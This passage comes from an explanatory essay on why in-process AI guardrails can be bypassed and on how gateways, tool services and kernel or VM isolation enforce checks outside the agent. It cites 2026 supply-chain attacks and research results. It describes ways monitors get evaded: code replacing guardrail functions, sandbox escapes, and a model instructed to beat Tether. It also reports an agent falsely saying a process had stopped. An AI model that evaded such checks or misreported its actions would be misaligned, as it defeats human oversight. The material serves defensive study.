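An agent can also keep credentials it no longer needs. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or revoke them between tasks. An agent might receive an email token for one task and still have it during the next, which doesn't involve email. Anyone who compromised the agent during the second task could use the email account. Microsoft suggests short-lived credentials as a partial remedy.

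Narrower tools would help more. If the shop replaced its database tool with one that returns only the order being discussed, the supplier's email could no longer be used to get the whole customer list. This resembles Hardy's idea of giving a program only the resources it needs for the request, and the NCC Group researcher's advice about specific, restricted tools.

### How one library can change another

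In Python and JavaScript, a module (a file or package of code) is normally an object in the running program, and its functions are values attached to names. Other code that loads the module usually gets the same object, so it can access the module's functions and, in most cases, replace them. The rest of the program may then call a replacement without any sign of the change.

Programmers routinely replace or modify code in a running program. Testing tools substitute a fake payment service for the real one. Instrumentation libraries modify a model client to record how long calls take or how much they cost, without changing the application's own code. The Java agents that Elasticsearch and OpenSearch use similarly modify the Java platform to install their checks.

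A guardrail written as an ordinary module is exposed in the same way. JavaScript code can prevent some tampering by keeping a variable private or freezing an object, and Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects. But developers have to design an application around such restrictions, and most haven't. An ordinary Python or JavaScript process therefore does not meet Anderson's second requirement, that programs must not be able to tamper with the check.

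Microsoft's *Agent OS*, the package page for the toolkit's policy engine, states that the engine is application-level Python code running in the same process as the agents, and that developers who want true isolation should use containers. Code that opens a file or starts another program directly through Python's standard library bypasses the engine. A compromised agent can also modify the audit log, so Microsoft recommends writing critical records to an outside system.

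The toolkit does include some defences against agents that try to weaken their own restrictions. A developer can freeze the policy engine after startup, so that later attempts to change the rules through its methods cause an error. The toolkit can also record a fingerprint of each tool's code, compare it before every call, and block any tool that somebody has altered or wrapped.

These defences are worth having against accidents and simple tampering. But the code that enforces the freeze and compares the fingerprints runs in the same process as the agent's code, so it needs protection too. The operating system could protect that code if it ran in a separate process, but within the same process the developer can only add more code with the same weakness.

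Some of the language around the toolkit obscures this limit. On the package page, Microsoft calls Agent OS "the only kernel-level governance layer", but explains further down that it does not provide isolation at the operating system's kernel level. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and the processor prevents ordinary programs from changing it. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post, mosiddi (2026) compares most agent frameworks to running every process as root, the Unix account with unlimited powers. The comparison describes the problem reasonably well, but adding a policy engine to a process doesn't reduce what the other code in that process can do.

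In a post about using the toolkit with its own agent framework, Microsoft (2026) presents the shared process as a convenience because developers can add controls without changing the agent or its tools. The agentgateway project (2026), which checks traffic between agents and their tools, accepts that developers can enforce policy inside the agent's software kit, but describes that location as "technically within an untrusted domain". The project has an interest in making this argument, but Microsoft's own list of limitations supports it.

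Model-written code gains this kind of access if it runs unrestricted in the host process, or if it escapes from a language-level sandbox inside that process, as has happened with smolagents' local executor. Even a model with no malicious intent may write code that avoids the guardrail, because a document told it to or because a direct call was the shortest way to finish a task.

### Why the API key is ambient authority

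Any library in the host process can usually read the model client's API key from an environment variable or from the client's memory. This access is a form of ambient authority, because the library has it without being given the key for a particular task.

The accounting program's chart plugin has no reason to contact a model, but if it runs unrestricted in the same process as the assistant, it can use the assistant's key to send the provider any request. The wrapper doesn't check these requests because the plugin never calls it. They carry the same key as guarded requests, so the provider can't use the key to tell them apart, and the accounting firm pays for both.

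A guardrail can therefore check every model call the application makes and still miss other uses of the application's key. A spending limit would reduce the cost of misuse, but it would not restore the guardrail's checks. Restoring them would require something outside the process to hold the key.

The process often also holds credentials more valuable than model keys. These may include database passwords or cloud service keys. A wrapper guardrail isn't meant to control access to them, so hostile code doesn't have to bypass it to reach them.

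### Compromised AI packages in 2026

The danger from malicious dependencies became real in 2026, when attackers published harmful versions of several widely used AI packages. OSV lists two compromised versions of LiteLLM from March, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

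On 11 May somebody published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, the Python package for Guardrails AI's guardrail library. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) describes it as part of a worm that steals credentials, tries to stay on the machine and spreads to every package it has access to. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) records that the same attackers also compromised Mistral's official Python client for its models.

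Security researchers found the malicious guardrails-ai version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it, according to CraftedSignal's *Malicious guardrails-ai 0.10.1 Package Published to PyPI* (2026). The maintainers reviewed their logs and found no evidence of stolen data. But they can't have known everything that happened on users' machines, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45758* still advises anyone who installed that version to replace every credential accessible from the machine, including keys for GitHub, cloud services and package registries. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* likewise tells users to stop using the package and clean affected systems.

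LiteLLM's next incident, in October, began with a key the company had leaked in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents, then removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to get an access token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, reports three stolen GitHub tokens in all and confirms that the project's release pipeline published the malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

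Singh (2026) explains in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware ran every time Python started. A program therefore did not have to make a model call to trigger it. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI providers' keys among the things the malware stole. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that it could also load more code from elsewhere.

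The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz, which Martin cites, put downloads at about 49,000, although a single organisation's automated builds can account for many of them. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Any model requests made with those credentials would have bypassed every guardrail in the victims' applications.

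These incidents are strong evidence that a dependency can misuse the credentials it can access. They are weaker evidence about tampering with guardrails, because the attackers wanted credentials and could get them without changing a guardrail's verdicts.

They also don't show that AI packages are unusually dangerous. The May campaign also hit packages for building websites and automating office work. But developers install a guardrail with the same powers as any other dependency. Java programs that granted AllPermission trusted their libraries in the same way, and most Python and JavaScript programs do so by default.

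### Where the comparison with sandboxes breaks down

Most people who attack a guardrail are in a much weaker position than those who attacked Java's sandbox. An applet's author could run code inside the process from the start and only had to find one unchecked path. Someone who can only send text cannot call a function unless the application calls it for them. If the shop's chatbot only writes replies, and the wrapper covers every message, a customer has no way to use the escapes that ended pysandbox and vm2. Høydahl's argument for Solr's agent relied on a similar difference between controlling a file name and controlling code.

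Detectors also make errors that the history of sandboxes does not explain, and that would persist even if the detectors ran on a separate machine nobody could tamper with. When Java's library checked whether a plugin could read a certain file, the policy determined the result, even if the policy was unwise. A detector can only estimate whether a message is an attempt to manipulate a model, which is often a matter of judgement. Microsoft observes that classifiers often receive a piece of text in isolation, without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read.

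These errors partly resemble the incomplete denylists in pysandbox and vm2. Microsoft warns that attack patterns missing from the toolkit's blocklists will pass, and mosiddi says that no built-in set of rules should be considered exhaustive. But nobody could list all the ways to phrase a request, whereas a complete list was at least conceivable for any one version of a Python runtime, which contains a finite number of functions.

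If the shop lets its chatbot run model-written programs or install packages in the chatbot's own process, the distinction between text and code disappears. The developers would then have to plan as if some customers could run code in the same process as the guardrail.

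## What changes when the check moves outside the process?

A check that runs in a separate program has its own memory and permissions, so a malicious library in the application cannot rewrite it. The library may still avoid the check by reaching the model or the company's data another way. Developers can put an outside check in four main places: a gateway in front of the model, the model provider's own service, a separate service that runs the agent's tools, and the operating system the agent runs on.

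### One chatbot, before and after a gateway

A gateway is a server that receives an application's model requests, checks them and passes them on. Adding one can take as little work as adding a wrapper. In the example in F5's *OpenAI compatibility*, the developer keeps OpenAI's ordinary model client and changes two settings: the address it sends requests to and the key it presents. With a gateway, a request from the shop's chatbot would go as follows:

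1. The chatbot sends the customer's message to the gateway, along with a token that only the gateway accepts.
2. The gateway checks the token and scans the message.
3. If the message passes, the gateway adds the provider's key and forwards the request to the provider.
4. The gateway checks the reply and returns it to the chatbot.

The gateway achieves complete mediation of model calls only if the chatbot has no other network route to a model and does not hold the provider's key. Suppose the shop starts with a wrapper, then adds a gateway but leaves the old key in an environment variable. It later removes the key, and finally configures a firewall to let the chatbot connect only to the gateway and the other services it needs.

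| Event | Wrapper only | Gateway added | Key removed too | Other routes closed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overnight job calls the provider with the old key | Unchecked | Unchecked | Fails | Fails |
| A malicious library calls the provider with the shop's key | Unchecked | Unchecked | Fails | Fails |
| A malicious library sends customer data to a model, using its maker's key | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Fails |
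| A malicious library calls the gateway with the shop's token | Does not arise | Checked | Checked | Checked |

The overnight job's failure is inconvenient but useful, because somebody will notice it and point the job at the gateway. The shop should also cancel the old key, since deleting it from the chatbot leaves any existing copies working.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling what agents do, applies the same network condition to tool-call gateways. Application code cannot bypass the gateway if the network sends all traffic through it. The gateway does not cover direct web requests, database connections, local files or shell commands.

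Several products keep keys out of the application's reach. In Docker's sandboxes for agents, the agent has only a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) on the host machine puts the real key into outgoing requests. NVIDIA describes a router that also removes any credentials the agent supplies, so a library can't substitute its maker's key in requests sent through that router. The proxy described in LangChain's *How auth proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* can also restrict which destinations the agent contacts.

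These products prevent code in the sandbox from copying the key, but not from using it. A malicious library can still send a request through the proxy, which will add the key. The operator therefore needs a check on the requests, and preferably a spending limit.

### Filters run by the provider

A provider can check text as part of the model call itself. AWS does this with guardrails in Bedrock, its service offering models from several companies. But according to Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, callers can leave the guardrail out unless the customer's access policy requires it.

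AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a way to require a specific guardrail. The access policy names the guardrail, and AWS rejects any request that doesn't use it. A developer who forgets the guardrail gets an error instead of an unchecked reply.

Since 2026, a company has also been able to set one guardrail for all its AWS accounts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), Bedrock applies it to every model call in those accounts, along with any guardrails that individual departments or applications have added. Administrators can still leave gaps, because AWS lets them exclude particular models or check only part of a prompt.

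Provider-side filters cover only the provider's own models. If the shop's chatbot can also reach another company's models, Bedrock's filter will not check those calls, so the shop still needs to control the chatbot's network routes.

### When only the decision moves

Some guardrails send text to a remote service for judgement but still rely on a library in the application to intercept it. HiddenLayer, a security company, publishes such a package for the OpenAI Agents SDK. The developer replaces the SDK's Agent class with HiddenLayer's version, which sends the agent's input and output, along with tool-call arguments and results, to the company's service. If the service returns a block decision, the package raises an exception in the application.

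Hostile code in the application cannot alter HiddenLayer's detector, and the company can improve the detector without waiting for users to install an update. But the detector checks only what the package sends. An agent that the developer builds with the ordinary class never contacts HiddenLayer, and code in the same process can interfere with the package as it could with any other wrapper. To remove private details from text instead of blocking it, the developer has to call extra functions. The package also needs its own credentials, which the developer puts in environment variables, so the process holds another secret that could leak.

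AWS has a similar option that lets applications using models outside Bedrock submit text to its guardrail service separately. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that intercepts the text and checks it with the same service. If the gateway is the application's only route to a model, application code cannot skip the check.

### A separate service for tools

A model gateway receives an agent's actions only as text. If the shop's model outputs a refund request, the gateway can block that reply before the chatbot acts on it. But the chatbot's process issues the refund, using the shop's credential for the payment service. A malicious library in that process could therefore issue a refund without calling a model, and the gateway would receive nothing to check.

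The shop can move that credential to a separate tool service. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a design for such a service. They work for the data company Redpanda, which runs a fuller version in production. If the shop's assistant asked for customer records, the service would handle the request as follows:

1. The service identifies the agent from information that the agent cannot set.
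2. It looks up two policies. The data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and a policy for the particular agent can only reduce this.
3. It refuses the request, holds it for outside approval or allows it, and may narrow it first, for example to one customer's orders.
4. It queries the database with a credential that the agent never receives.
5. It removes any records and fields the agent may not have, then returns the rest.

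The team tested a simplified version with 71 tasks, four models and imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% when agents had only written rules in their prompts, and 0.2% when they also had the tool service. The team estimated that the tool service reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points when each group of related tasks had equal weight.

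The prompt rules mostly affected what agents told the user. They cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages did little better. In a test with one of the four agent models, 58.6% of trials still failed, because the reviewer acted after the data had reached the agent and the changes had gone through.

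The service also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, since the policy called for refusing or holding 12 of the 71 tasks. The policy should intervene in most of the tasks tested, so the drop is weak evidence of how the service would affect ordinary work. The share of trials in which agents finished the permitted work safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

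Four answers still contained a protected email address that the agent had worked out from a person's name and the company's usual address format. The results also depend on the team's assumption that every tool call goes through the service. The team did not measure the delay the service adds.

An agent's tools can themselves be dangerous. Many agents reach their tools through small programs called MCP servers, which often run with all of the agent's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each server in a restricted environment with a list of the files, networks and secrets it may use. The team generated these lists automatically from the servers' code and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. The developers who replied said 80.9% were correct without changes. The restrictions blocked most of the attacks the team tried, but they cannot stop a server from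 misusing access that its list allows.

A monitor can be outside the agent and still cover only some of its actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which treats the agent as untrusted and checks each proposed action against formal rules before it runs. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) notes that FORGE does not cover shell commands or direct network connections.

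### Isolating the whole agent

Hempel and colleagues avoid this gap by putting the whole agent, including its tools and any programs it writes, in a small virtual machine. Their system, Kairos, works on what crosses the machine's boundary:

1. The agent's changes to files go into a temporary layer, and a firewall sends all its network traffic to a proxy.
2. A policy refuses what the operator has forbidden and releases what clearly comes from trusted sources.
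3. Kairos holds other actions where it can, while the agent carries on as if they had happened.
4. Before a held action becomes permanent, a person or another model decides whether to release it.

Delaying the decision helps because an action may look harmless until the agent does something else. For example, a file the agent installed may later try to send out a private key. But Kairos's proxy logs what the agent sends to its model provider and lets it through unchecked, so anyone who wants to check prompts also needs a guardrail.

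*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. It also tracks where confidential data goes. For example, an agent may be allowed to upload a report, but Tether refuses the same upload command once the agent has copied confidential data into the report. This catches leaks made up of individually permitted steps but, like Microsoft's specification, depends on correct labels.

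*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions in the operating system's kernel. The agent can add rules for itself but cannot weaken those that its operator loaded beforehand. Code in the kernel is separate from the process it monitors, so it is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026).

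| System | Main test result | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues | Blocked most threats from several malicious tool servers | 0.6 ms on average |
| Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues | Successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7% | About 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.15 ms per network request; 17.7% more model text on harmless tasks |
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 4.7% of harmless runs | Significant, but not quantified |
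| ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues | Detected 77.2% of rule violations, against 34–40% for three other kinds of check | 1.9% when replaying an agent's actions, up to 8.4% when compiling Linux |

These figures come from different tests, so they are not a ranking. The Kairos result is from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools, so an adapter turned the tool calls into the kind of event Kairos normally observes. The test therefore measured the policy and the deciding model, not the virtual machine.

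Tether's perfect score excludes attacks it cannot model, such as those using background processes or databases, though a stricter policy can block many of these outright. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as malicious edits to a file the agent is allowed to change. In the team's analysis, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by examining content. Within its scope, Tether did better than Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a model to review commands. With its default settings, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.

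ActPlane did better mostly because it caught violations hidden in scripts or other programs, which checks on tool calls rarely detected. It still missed more than a fifth of violations, often because a model had turned the written policy into rules that were too narrow.

Developers still have to look for missing checks after moving enforcement to the operating system. When a model was instructed to get past an early version of Tether, 40% of its attacks succeeded. Fixing gaps in how Tether tracked files brought that figure down to zero over three versions.

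*Sandlock* (2026) describes a lightweight process sandbox for Linux that adds about 5 ms at startup and needs no administrator rights. It might suit small organisations, which Høydahl suspected seldom configure operating-system restrictions.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that any real defence for agents must be a reference monitor outside the model. Its experiments with three command-line agents give good reasons not to rely on an agent's account of events. One boundary existed only in the tool that enforced it, a resumed session accepted a forged record, and a process kept running after the agent reported that the process had stopped. But an ordinary wrapper is also outside the model, and being outside the model does not by itself protect a monitor from hostile code in the same process.

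### Delay, missing context and central failures

The measured delays are small compared with the seconds a model often takes to reply. A detector that is itself a large model adds much more delay, wherever it runs. In Millstone and colleagues' test, the reviewing model needed 930 extra model calls, while the tool service needed none.

Missing context is usually a bigger problem. Errico notes that a gateway receives requests and responses but not the agent's internal state. It doesn't receive the user's original request either, unless the application passes it on. The kernel has even less context. It can record that a process opened a connection and wrote some data, but not that the agent was emailing a customer. Errico therefore rates kernel checks as the weakest at interpreting actions, though the hardest to bypass. These ratings are Errico's own judgement and were not measured.

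Hempel and colleagues' results give an idea of how much missing context limits agents. Agents completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks when Kairos refused everything its policy could not confirm, but 85.1% when another model could consider the user's task and the agent's earlier actions. However, that model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it.

A central service is also a more valuable target. Errico warns that anyone who compromises the policy engine or its records undermines all of its guarantees. If a company moves every application's keys into a gateway, one compromise can expose them all. LiteLLM, which often runs as a gateway, had compromised releases that stole AI providers' keys.

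Configuration errors spread further too. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that one malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call fail across the organisation it applies to. Kong's gateway can instead let violations through, because its mode for trying out new rules records violations without blocking them, and the operator has to remember to switch blocking back on.

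### What a wrapper still does better

A wrapper can use any data the application has. Before the shop issues a refund, a guardrail in the chatbot can compare the amount with the price of the order, confirm that the customer is logged in, and check whether an employee has already refunded the order. A gateway could make these checks only if the application sent it the same data, and it would have to rely on the application to send that data correctly.

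A wrapper can also remove a phone number before the message leaves the process. If another company runs the gateway, that company receives the number before the gateway can remove it.

Developers also get clearer errors from a wrapper. Its exception appears at the line that made the call, can name the rule involved, and shows up in an ordinary test on a laptop. An outside check may return only a failed connection or a refusal. Explanations also help agents comply. Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane with and without messages explaining why it had blocked an action. With the messages, ActPlane detected the violation and the agent then complied in 86 of 114 cases. Without them, both happened in only 27 cases, although ActPlane detected nearly as many violations.

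Errico recommends combining several kinds of check. The shop's chatbot could still compare each refund with the order, while a separate refund service enforces a maximum amount. If hostile code disabled the wrapper, it could issue refunds that no order justified, but none above the maximum.
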